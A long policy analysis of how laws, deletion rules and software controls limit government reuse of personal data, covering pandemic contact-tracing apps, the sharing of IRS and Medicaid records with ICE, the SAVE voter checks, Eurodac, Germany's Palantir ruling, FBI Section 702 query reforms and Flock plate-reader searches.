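SafeWA is better evidence that a law can bind, because the same police force and database can be compared before and after the ban. Before it, police applied for data seven times in about six months and refused a request to stop. After it, the health department could no longer lawfully hand the data over, and no later police access has come to light. The wording of the law probably matters too. The Western Australian, Singaporean and federal Australian laws all stated that they prevailed over other statutes, whereas German prosecutors treated their country's law as one they could weigh against the needs of an investigation.

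Germany is the best place to test whether an app's architecture prevents misuse, because Luca and the Corona-Warn-App operated there at the same time, under the same police and courts. The Corona-Warn-App held no data the Mainz police could have used. Low use can't explain why nobody misused it, since Germans downloaded it tens of millions of times.

The Corona-Warn-App was safer because its main function never recorded who had been where, not because it lacked a central database. The paper lists in German bars and restaurants weren't in a central database either, but an officer could ask the restaurant for its list, and the Koblenz review found more cases of investigators using paper than using Luca. TraceTogether kept its logs on people's own phones, yet police could order someone to hand over the phone.

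### When the data had to go

Deletion requirements worked best when data was erased automatically after a set time. TraceTogether devices erased their logs after 25 days, and the decentralised apps erased theirs after about two weeks, so no one had to decide that the pandemic was over.

Singapore's law let a minister decide when the tracing system was no longer needed and the data already uploaded had to be deleted. The health ministry stopped all uploads on 26 April 2022, according to its *TraceTogether Data* (2023), but the minister did not declare the system unnecessary until January 2024. The government had deleted the tracing data by 1 February, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). It had kept uploaded contact records for up to 21 months after it stopped collecting them, in case a severe outbreak required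 a restart.

The government made one exception, allowing police to keep the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. The reason is sensible, but it is odd given Tan's statement that the request had produced no useful data. Perhaps the police obtained records from someone other than the suspect.

Western Australia also retained some check-in data. SafeWA deleted ordinary check-ins after 28 days, but the health department could copy check-ins linked to an infection into its wider tracing system, which stored information indefinitely. The auditor general criticised the department for telling the public so little about it (iTnews' *WA Health criticised over Covid-19 data management*).

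### What the safest design cost

Health offices could not use the Corona-Warn-App to trace anyone. According to an official reply published by FragDenStaat (2021), a German freedom of information website, the app collected no personal contact details and did not involve health offices. Staff could not phone the people it warned, check whether they had stayed at home or notice that many of them had been at the same nightclub. Luca was created partly to fill this gap.

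Central records helped contact tracing in some places. Singapore's government said that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. One German health office reported that it had used Luca data in only five cases, but had warned about 6,000 people as a result, mostly visitors to nightclubs and similar events (FragDenStaat (2021)). Neither figure measures how many infections the data prevented.

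Decentralised apps could also save lives. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 how many infections the app for England and Wales, which used the Apple and Google system, had prevented in its first three months. Their central estimates were about 284,000 and 594,000, depending on the method. The estimates differ so much partly because the app didn't report whom it had warned, which made its effect hard to measure. COVIDSafe, which used a central data store, achieved far less, although Australia also had far fewer infections to trace.

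The claim that the decentralised design was the strongest protection mostly holds, and the design was still useful despite its privacy. It suited a system whose only task was to warn people. It could not serve a health department that needed to phone them, which requires names and numbers.

Governments also had less choice over architecture than this comparison implies. Balakrishnan complained in 2020 that iPhones suspended TraceTogether's Bluetooth scanning when the app was in the background, and that talks with Apple had not solved the problem. Apple and Google gave reliable background scanning only to apps that used their decentralised system. Germany switched from a planned centralised app to a decentralised one in April 2020, while Singapore handed out millions of Bluetooth tokens. Apple and Google had set a stricter limit than many governments wanted, but they could have relaxed it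 with a software update.

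## How do exceptions and later laws change what government data may be used for?

Laws protected pandemic tracing data better than promises did, but most laws contain exceptions, and a legislature can rewrite the law itself. In 2025 and 2026 the US government used tax and health records to look for people to deport, and a benefits database to check voter rolls. It argued that existing law allowed this, and courts partly agreed. The EU opened an asylum database to the police by replacing the law that governed it. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that even a parliament may not let police combine their old data however they like.

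A government can get past a purpose limit lawfully in several ways:

- It can rely on broad wording. A US law of 1996 requires immigration officials to confirm a person's citizenship or immigration status to any government agency that asks "for any purpose authorized by law".
- It can use an exception that was in the law from the start, usually one for law enforcement.
- An agency can publish a notice of a new use, or sign an agreement with another agency.
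- The legislature can pass a new statute. By May 2026 at least five US states had told their health agencies to report people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, if their immigration status was in doubt, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services provide DHS with personal information*.

### The Privacy Act and "routine use"

The US Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that federal agencies look up by a person's name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies.

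The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency decides what is compatible. It must publish each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comments, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Many agencies list a dozen or more, often including one for passing evidence of possible lawbreaking to whoever enforces the relevant law.

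Courts have occasionally limited which disclosures agencies may treat as "routine". In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled on a case in which Navy investigators had told a Marine reservist's civilian employer about a criminal inquiry into his conduct. It held that a compatible use requires some real convergence between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. Without that requirement, an agency could make almost any disclosure "routine" by announcing it.

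A separate exception for law enforcement has no compatibility test. The head of the agency that wants the record sends a written request stating which part the agency needs and the lawful enforcement activity it is for.

The Act has two other weaknesses. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover most of the people immigration officers are looking for. It also gives people little power to get a court order stopping a disclosure in advance. They can claim damages afterwards, but only for a wilful violation and, since 2012, only for financial loss they can prove. Opponents in the recent cases have therefore relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned agency decisions.

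### Tax records

Congress gave tax records much stronger protection. Until 1976 the president could decide by executive order which agencies saw tax returns. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it unless the other agency met strict conditions, as Raymond (2026) recounts in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to five years. The rule protects noncitizens as fully as citizens, as Public Citizen, an advocacy group that brought one of the lawsuits, stressed after the latest ruling.

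One exception covers investigations of crimes unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why it needs the information. The IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it solely for that purpose.

In April 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to share information under this exception with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS checked the list against its records by computer and returned 47,289 addresses. In about 90% of the successful cases, the computer matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing the address ICE had supplied, which only had to include five or nine digits, like a US postcode (Congressional Research Service, *Updates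 on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2026). The district court observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an answer (Thomson Reuters, *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*).

In February 2026 the same appeals court refused to block the agreement, because the tax code allows the IRS to give out an address in response to a proper request, and nothing in the text rules out requests made only to get addresses, or made in bulk. But on 8 September it upheld an order blocking the matching procedure, which did not require ICE to supply a real address or limit the results to people working on each case. According to the government, a single ICE employee had received all the results.

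The written agreement was therefore probably lawful, but the computer procedure probably wasn't. One group of opponents sued in March 2025, before the agencies had signed the agreement, but lost because the agreement was all it could challenge. By the time another group got the procedure blocked in November, the addresses had already been sent.

Under the court order, the IRS can still share information if it strictly follows the statute and notifies the district court first. The appeals court approved of the notice requirement because unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). A separate February order from a Massachusetts court bars ICE and DHS from using the addresses they already have. The government appealed, and another appeals court scheduled the hearing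 for 7 October.

### Medicaid records

The government promised Medicaid patients much stricter limits on the use of their data than the law required. People without legal status generally can't enrol in Medicaid, but the programme pays for some of their emergency treatment, so its records include some of them. Since at least 2013, ICE's policy had been not to use this data for immigration enforcement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme nationally, told patients on its website that it used their information only to run its health programmes.

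In June 2025 CMS began giving Medicaid data to ICE without telling patients or the states, which run Medicaid jointly with the federal government. The agencies signed an agreement in July that reportedly covered 79 million people. Twenty states sued, and on 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the sharing of their data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) held that the agencies had probably acted arbitrarily because they did not weigh the consequences of dropping a policy that people relied on, but it did not hold that the new use was forbidden.

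That left the agencies free to try again with better reasons. ICE wrote a memo defending the new policy in late October, and CMS published a notice in the Federal Register in November. In a second order, on 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the two documents "hardly masterpieces" but found them sufficient to justify sharing basic details. CMS could now share six items about people living in the country unlawfully: citizenship status, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. The judge blocked the sharing of all other data from the 22 states that had by then sued, including medical records and any data on citizens and lawful residents.

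CMS and ICE broke the new limit within days of the order:

1. On 7 January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally.
2. On 19 January it sent records on 5,948 refugees in Minnesota. About 50 were US citizens or nationals.
3. On 9 June it sent the first file again, apparently by accident, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.

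The third transfer happened even though the judge had paused sharing for immigration enforcement in late May. ICE had also passed data to Palantir, a data analytics company whose ELITE app shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE sent the data over a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the file. In July ICE deleted its own copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had one. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that no copies remained.

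Five Democratic senators doubt that three such transfers could be accidental. They suggested in a letter to DHS that the agencies "may not even have tried" to comply (Senator Markey's office (2026)). The government calls the transfers inadvertent and told the court that nobody had used the file for enforcement. Either explanation is bad for people who rely on the limit, because the court allowed ICE to have only some rows and columns of a database, and CMS couldn't reliably separate them from the rest.

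On 3 September Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on people with valid visas. He told both sides to agree on rules for people with temporary permission to stay, such as those brought to the country as children, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). The limits protect only data from the states that sued.

### The government's argument for sharing

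The government's legal argument is strong for Medicaid addresses. A 1952 provision of US immigration law requires every federal agency to give immigration authorities, on request, whatever its records show about the identity and location of foreigners in the country. Chhabria could hardly imagine a clearer instruction from Congress. In a footnote to the August order, he doubted whether CMS could ever have kept its promise if DHS had objected. Similarly, a minister in Singapore promised to limit the use of TraceTogether data that an older law already let the police obtain.

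ICE also argues that the data isn't really new to it, since foreigners usually have to tell DHS where they live. On this view, someone who failed to do so has no good claim to have another agency withhold that information. In its memo, ICE gave "little to no weight" to the reliance of people unlawfully in the country.

Efficiency is another reason to share data between agencies. It is wasteful for one agency to search for an address that another already has, and checking records across agencies can catch people who claim benefits they aren't entitled to. An executive order of March 2025, titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, told agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to remove internal rules that stood in the way.

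Sharing data can damage the programme that collected it. People who fear that a hospital visit will lead ICE to their home may stay away, and so may their children, many of whom are citizens. In a survey cited in the senators' letter, about one in seven immigrant adults said they or a relative had avoided medical care because of immigration fears. Those fears have many causes, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of sharing Medicaid data. An agency that counts the addresses it gains should also count the missed treatment, but Chhabria found no sign that anyone had done so before the first transfers.

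The efficiency argument also assumes that agencies will share only what the law allows. In both the tax and Medicaid cases, the law permitted narrow sharing, but agencies transferred data in bulk beyond that permission. The tax statute requires individual justification, even though checking each of the 1.28 million requests by hand would have been slow. In September, the appeals court called the government's complaint about hindering law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

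### From benefit checks to voter checks

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) programme grew out of a 1986 immigration law. Benefit offices used SAVE to ask the immigration service whether applicants had the legal status they claimed. The broad wording of a 1996 law later allowed DHS to let states use it to check voters too, and some had done so for years before 2025. But officials usually had to enter a number issued by the immigration authorities, so they couldn't look up people born in the United States.

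In spring 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records. States could now upload long lists of voters and search by Social Security number, for free. SAVE had been a tool for checking immigrants who applied for benefits, but states could now use it to check the citizenship of nearly any American. DHS published its Privacy Act notice for the expanded system on 31 October, months after states had begun using it.

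By January 2026, states had checked about 49.5 million voter registrations, and DHS had referred about 10,000 people, or 0.02%, for investigation. Those referrals include mistakes, since Social Security records can be out of date for people who became citizens after they got their number. In Travis County, Texas, election officials found that about a quarter of the voters SAVE had flagged had already shown proof of citizenship.

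The League of Women Voters and others sued in September 2025. In November a federal judge doubted that the expansion was lawful but refused to suspend it, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm before the case was decided. Plaintiffs in privacy cases often face this obstacle because the harm may come later. For example, a person who might wrongly lose their voter registration next year has trouble proving it now.

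The Justice Department also asked states for their full voter lists, including sensitive details, and sued many that refused. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed its case against California. The states were in a better position than taxpayers or Medicaid patients because they held the lists and could refuse to send them until a court ruled.

Officers also went looking for noncitizen voters in person. In October 2026 a judge ordered the administration to halt such investigations in nine states, according to ABC News' *Judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation in 9 states* (2026). The judge found that the field operations probably violated the Voting Rights Act, which bans voter intimidation (NPR's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026)). The ruling limits what officers may do with a list of names but doesn't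 settle whether or how the government may match data to compile one.

### How Eurodac became a police database

The EU openly changed the purpose of Eurodac, its asylum fingerprint database, through legislation. Eurodac began operating in 2003 to help apply the rule that one country is responsible for each asylum application. If someone applied in Germany, officials could check whether Italy or Greece had already taken that person's fingerprints. The original regulation covered people aged 14 and over and did not let police search the database.

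The European Commission proposed police access to asylum seekers' data in 2009 and again in 2012. It argued that officers investigating terrorism had no efficient way to find out which country held information on an asylum seeker. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers should be subject to this access when other people were not, and that already having the data did not justify it. The European Parliament and the Council nevertheless adopted the change in 2013.

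From July 2015, police forces and Europol, the EU police agency, could compare fingerprints with Eurodac in cases of terrorism or other serious crime. They had to search other fingerprint databases first, have reasonable grounds to think Eurodac would help, and get each request approved by a separate checking authority. The law ruled out routine mass comparisons.

The new purpose also applied to old data. Under the original rules, the system blocked a person's fingerprints once a country had recognised that person as a refugee. The 2013 regulation unblocked these records and let police search them for three years after the person received protection. A criminal search in 2015 could therefore return fingerprints that a refugee gave in 2012, when the law allowed no police use.

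A further regulation, adopted in 2024 with a start date of 12 June 2026, turns Eurodac into a much more general migration database.

| | Original system | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Also controlling irregular migration, tracking onward movement, supporting resettlement and protecting children |
| Data | Fingerprints and a few details | Also facial images, names and copies of identity documents |
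| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Storage after an irregular border crossing | 2 years | 5 years |
| Police searches | None | Terrorism and other serious crime |

Each expansion went through years of public negotiation, with published drafts and objections, but this did little to help the people in the database. Asylum seekers can't vote in the countries that hold their data, and they can't refuse to give fingerprints without endangering their asylum claims. Individuals usually can't challenge an EU regulation directly in the EU's courts. They have to wait for it to affect them and then persuade a national court to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

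### The German judgment on combining police data

In Germany, people could challenge the law itself. Police in the state of Hesse had been using Palantir software, called hessenDATA, since 2017. It connects databases the police already hold, such as case files and phone data from earlier investigations, and shows links between people, places and objects. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but had not yet used it. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that both laws violated the right to control one's personal data.

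The court held that analysing this data can intrude on people's privacy in two ways, even though the police had obtained all of it lawfully. First, it can change the purpose for which police use the data. Under a test from 2016, police may use data from a serious intrusion, such as a wiretap, for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Second, the analysis can produce knowledge that none of the original files contains.

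Suppose a woman reports a stolen bicycle, witnesses a fight a year later and once phones a plumber whom police are investigating. Three different officers record these facts, each for a good reason. Software that combines the records may show a person who keeps appearing near crimes, a pattern an officer reading one file at a time could not easily have noticed. She did nothing to invite suspicion. The court was particularly worried about people like her, who end up in police records as victims, witnesses or chance contacts.

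How serious the intrusion is depends on how much data the software may use, what kind, and what it may do with it. A simple search for one name is fairly mild. Open-ended searches for patterns, or software that rates how dangerous people are, intrude much more deeply, and the court warned that self-learning systems could carry special risks. The conditions get stricter as the intrusion gets deeper:

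- If the law sets few limits on data and methods, police may run an analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life, physical safety or freedom, and only against an identifiable danger. Known facts must point to a particular kind of event and to the people likely to be involved.
- If the legislature narrows the data and methods, it can allow analysis for less important interests or at an earlier stage. It must set the main limits itself, and any details it leaves to officials must be made public.

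Hesse and Hamburg had both allowed analysis to help prevent serious crimes in general, without requiring such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately. It let Hesse keep using its provision until the end of September 2023, under tighter conditions, because its police were already using the system thousands of times a year.

Hesse rewrote its law that summer, with different conditions for different depths of analysis, and kept the software. North Rhine-Westphalia was already using Palantir, and Bavaria passed a law for its own system in 2024. The GFF, a German civil rights group that helped bring the 2023 case, filed complaints against both states' laws. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, before its police had the legal power to use the product. The state parliament granted that power in November. By then the state had committed about €25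 million, which gave legislators a reason to approve a system they were supposed to judge freely.

The judgment has therefore changed the rules for using the software but has not slowed its spread. It is harder to tell whether the rules constrain officers in practice, because an officer has to decide whether a danger is identifiable before using the software, and the people whose names come up will rarely find out.

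### Who could change the purpose, and who could object in time?

| Data | Who could change its use | Public beforehand? | Could anyone sue before the data moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax records | Congress, though the IRS designed the matching procedure | The agreement partly, the procedure no | Yes, but that challenge failed |
| Medicaid records | Two agencies | No, journalists revealed the first transfer | Not before the first transfer |
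| SAVE | DHS, under a broad statute | The official notice came months late | The suit came after searches had begun |
| Eurodac | European Parliament and Council | Yes, for years | Hardly, for individuals |
| German police data | State parliaments, within constitutional limits | The laws were public | Yes in Hamburg, but Hesse was already using its system |

Requiring a legislature to act makes a change slower and more visible, as Eurodac shows, but it doesn't make the change narrower. The US agencies moved much faster, but their changes were easier to reverse on procedural grounds, and the agencies then had to publish their reasons. The people in the database could not veto a change under either process, whether it involved a debate in Parliament or a notice in the Federal Register.

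Germany adds a constitutional limit that an ordinary legislative majority can't remove. The US Constitution has no settled equivalent for data the government already holds, so American judges mostly asked whether agencies had followed the statutes and explained their decisions. If Congress amended the tax code to allow bulk requests, the September ruling would lose most of its effect.

The timing of the court ruling mattered at least as much as the legal standard. When the court struck down the Hamburg police's new power, they had not yet used it to analyse anyone's data, so there was nothing to retrieve. In the Medicaid case, the states won an order to protect their data, but ICE was still finding copies of it six months later.

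## Can search software hold its users to a stated purpose?

Search software can prevent accidental searches and make people write down a reason, but it can't verify that the reason is true. Two American systems require users to say why they are searching. The FBI uses one to look for Americans in data collected under Section 702, and police forces use the other to trace cars through cameras made by the company Flock. After the FBI changed its software and approval rules, its recorded searches for Americans fell from almost three million in 2021 to a few thousand a year. On Flock's network, officers often gave reasons as vague as "investigation", and the logs showed searches that some states had tried to prevent.

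### How the FBI misused its searches

The FBI receives messages from only about 3% of Section 702's foreign targets, but these include messages to and from Americans. Staff search the messages by name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting it will find some, and be narrow enough not to return much else.

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that, from about 2016, the department's reviewers found more and more improper searches, often because staff misunderstood the rules. A tool for "batch jobs" made this worse by letting someone run thousands of searches with a single justification. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government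 searches.

The violations continued. FBI staff ran improper searches on people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack of January 2021, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Other violations were accidental. The software searched Section 702 data along with other FBI databases unless the user excluded it, so some staff didn't know they were searching intercepted messages. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would overlook a threat.

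### What the FBI changed

| Change | Start | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 2019 | Users must justify each search for an American |
| Exclusion by default | Summer 2021 | Users must choose to include Section 702 data |
| Approval of batches | June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches, and since September 2023 all batches |
| Approval of sensitive searches | March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians or journalists, for example |
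| Discipline | June 2023 | Repeated negligence can cost someone their access |
| New statute | April 2024 | A lawyer or supervisor must approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit them all |

The FBI had to change how users give their written reasons twice. At first, users could pick a ready-made reason from a menu, and the court doubted that this counted as a statement of facts. In autumn 2021 the FBI required users to type their own explanation before seeing the results. Some staff found ways to read the results without typing anything, so since September 2023 users have had to give the reason before the search runs.

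The 2024 law wrote several existing FBI rules into statute, so the FBI can no longer drop them on its own. These rules include the default, the written reasons, the approval of batch searches and the disciplinary system. The law also added the approval of individual searches, the full audit and the near-ban on ordinary criminal searches.

Discipline has been mild in practice. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under the new system and found six employees negligent. One had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid typing a reason. All six lost access to the data and had to retrain. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

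### The yearly counts

| Year to 30 November | Recorded searches for Americans | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These figures count distinct search terms, not people or individual searches. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) explains that the FBI counts each term once a year, however often staff use it. Someone whose name, passport number and two email addresses the FBI searched would count four times. If a batch contains 50 terms and only one relates to an American, all 50 count.

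With repeated searches excluded, the recorded number of Section 702 searches fell by about half, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. Older figures included repeats, which is why some accounts give up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by supporters of a warrant requirement, links the fall to 57,094 with the change in counting, but the 119,383 figure for 2022 already uses the new method.

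The 2021 total is also a poor baseline because one investigation into foreign cyberattacks on US infrastructure accounted for most of that year's increase. The 2022 figure is still 86% lower than the 2020 figure.

### How much did each change contribute?

The new default probably did the most to reduce searches. In April 2022 the surveillance court called it the "only apparent explanation" for a steep fall during the three months after the change. However, the FBI had started requiring lawyers' approval for large batches of searches the same summer the default changed, and DOJ OIG links the fall to both. The default removed many searches that nobody had meant to run, so the fall is little evidence of whether staff became more careful.

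Requiring approval seems to have made batches rarer and less likely to include improper searches. Reviewers had blamed batches for tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021. After the FBI extended the approval rule to every batch, they found that only two searches in batches failed the legal test. Staff ran about 50 approved batches a quarter for most of 2022, but no more than ten a quarter from late 2023 to May 2025.

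The 90% fall in 2024 is harder to explain. The new law took effect on 20 April, almost five months into the counting year, and the discipline rules were less than a year old. DOJ OIG reported that nobody had analysed the causes. Witnesses blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of the penalties for an improper search, which some staff called "FISA jail". But the witnesses who ran searches themselves said their colleagues were reluctant to search and they were not.

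In 2025 the FBI ran 3,486 searches in batches, and a few large batches can raise a total this low. The small rise that year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that staff became less careful.

The quality of the recorded searches also improved. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year after the 2024 law, reviewers checked 9,089 searches labelled as being for Americans, and 68 failed, or 0.7%. Of those, 37 contained typing errors, 13 were broader than they should have been and 18 lacked enough supporting facts. (The total is higher than the official count because it includes repeated searches.)

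These rates suggest that the reforms also discouraged lawful searches. If reviewers were already passing about 97% of searches in 2022, improper searches can't account for much of the 95% fall over the next two years. Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff are missing threats. That is possible, but not every lawful search is useful, and many return nothing.

### The searches nobody counted

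In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff could search for Americans without the software recording it. A user looking at a foreign target's messages could open a list of people the target had been in touch with and select one. The lawyers concluded that each selection was a separate search, which required its own reason and approval if the person was American. The software had not prompted users for either, and it kept no record from which anyone could reconstruct the searches.

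The lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would probably have met the legal test, because each one only narrowed an earlier search. Even so, Just Security points out that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it in a new form. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that the software now records and restricts each use of the filter as a separate search.

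The problem may be wider. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, noted that when the surveillance court renewed the programme in March 2026, it objected to tools that agencies had built for processing messages. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using another filter that avoided the rules, and the National Security Agency and CIA had similar ones. Senator Wyden (2026) said in a June letter to colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The ruling is still secret, so it is hard to know how serious the abuses were.

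Official accounts are more positive. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that staff of the federal privacy board concluded in April 2026 that the reforms were having their intended effect. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, but that rate covers only searches that FBI staff had themselves labelled as being for Americans. Reviewers also checked a sample of 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners and found 64 that were for Americans. That error rate is low, but the sample alone was larger than the year's total of searches labelled as being for Americans, and nobody reviews all the searches labelled as being for foreigners.

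The inspector general also worried that the checks might not last. The FBI's internal audit office has never been fully staffed, and in 2025 the FBI began folding it into another division. The legal duty to audit every search was itself set to expire on 20 April 2026. The FBI said it would keep working with the Justice Department to review every search for an American.

The FBI refused to keep records of sensitive searches that its deputy director turned down. A former deputy director, Paul Abbate, told the inspector general that he had rejected several, some because a less intrusive method was available. Those rejections are good evidence that the approval requirement was a binding limit, but without records nobody can say how often it changed what the FBI did.

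### The case for a warrant

Just Security gives three main arguments for the warrant requirement that Congress rejected in 2024:

- The Fourth Amendment relies on review by someone outside the agency. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the stored messages is a separate event from collecting them, with its own constitutional test. A lower court later ruled in the same case that such searches ordinarily require a warrant, as EFF's *Decoding 702* explains.
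- The fall in searches has weakened the objection that courts could not cope. Most proposals would require a warrant only if a first check showed that the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's own figures, that would cut the number of applications by 62% to 98%.
- A judge's decision would relieve staff of some internal checks and of the fear of punishment. If the facts were too weak, the judge would simply refuse.

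Intelligence officials reply that warrants would slow national security investigations, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reported. A warrant also normally requires probable cause, which the FBI may not have when it is trying to protect someone. ODNI estimates that 786 search terms in 2025 were used mainly to protect the person concerned, such as a possible cyberattack victim. Exceptions for consent and emergencies could cover many of these cases, though the FBI can't easily ask for consent before it knows who the victims are.

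On balance, the fall in the number of searches makes a warrant rule more practical than it was in 2021. A judge, who doesn't work for the agency that wants the messages, can test the facts behind a stated purpose before anyone reads them. But a warrant rule would not have stopped the uncounted searches, because neither the staff nor the software treated them as searches.

### How Flock's network search works

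Flock Safety supplies cameras to thousands of American police forces, as well as to businesses and residents' associations. The cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. Flock's software stores the plate, time and place with details such as the car's make and colour, normally for 30 days.

Each police force decides whether to share its cameras with particular forces, with its whole state or with the country. A force that wants to search nationally has to share its own cameras in return. An officer can then type in one plate and search tens of thousands of cameras at once. The officer must fill in a reason field, but usually doesn't need approval from a lawyer, a supervisor or a judge.

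The software records the search in the log of the officer's own force and in the log of every force whose cameras the search covered. A small town's log can therefore list searches by police a thousand miles away. In many states, anyone can request that log under public records law.

### What the logs revealed

In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported on the Flock search log of Danville, Illinois. It found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose, giving reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but it could get results by asking a local officer.

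The site also reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched for a woman using more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. The reason entered for the search was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said that the woman's family feared for her safety, and Flock defended the search as an attempt to find a missing person. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described records showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. Both purposes may have been real, and the log entry isn't enough to determine which mattered more.

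The foundation later analysed about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies. It found hundreds connected with protests, and many with a stated reason as vague as "investigation" or "suspect". Auditors can't check reasons this vague, but they aren't evidence of misuse, since an officer in a hurry may type the same word when searching for a stolen car.

A specific reason can also be false. In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief used Flock to track a former girlfriend's car 164 times in 2023, and also tracked her new boyfriend's car. The chief entered made-up police reasons for the searches, and the software accepted them.

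### What state audits found

Illinois bars police from sharing license plate data with other states for enforcing abortion or immigration laws. After the Texas search, the office of the Illinois secretary of state examined data from one suburb, Mount Prospect, and counted 262 immigration-related searches in the first months of 2025. In August it announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras. Flock said it had been running limited pilots with federal agencies and paused them.

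In Mount Prospect, the reason field provided a record of the misuse because officers had openly stated a purpose that Illinois law didn't allow. The federal access in the Illinois findings was a separate failure of sharing permissions, which a reason field can't correct.

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington found that at least eight police forces in Washington State had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched data from other forces that had not knowingly agreed to this.

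In 2020, before Flock's network grew so large, California's state auditor examined four police forces that used plate readers, mostly from another supplier. The auditor criticised them for not checking whether their officers' searches were proper.

### What Flock and the cities changed

In 2025 Flock began blocking searches of cameras in some states if the user's stated reason contained words linked to immigration or abortion. It also removed federal agencies from national and statewide searches, so a police force had to choose to share with each agency individually. Flock later added a menu of offence types to the reason field, which makes logs easier to sort. But the FBI's experience suggests that a menu encourages people to pick whichever entry lets them continue.

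The word filter has the same weakness. It stops an officer who types "immigration", but not one who types "investigation" for the same search. It may even make the logs less informative, because officers learn which words it blocks.

Some cities left the network. Austin, Texas, let its contract lapse in June 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August. In February 2026, Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras after the police found that outside agencies had searched the city's data without permission. Other cities kept their cameras but limited who could search them.

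### Why a typed reason can't verify a purpose

| | FBI searches for Americans | Flock network searches |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Leaves out Section 702 data | Covers every force that shares with the searcher |
| Effort required | A written explanation and an approval form | A short entry in a reason field |
| Prior approval | A lawyer, or the deputy director for the most sensitive searches | Usually none |
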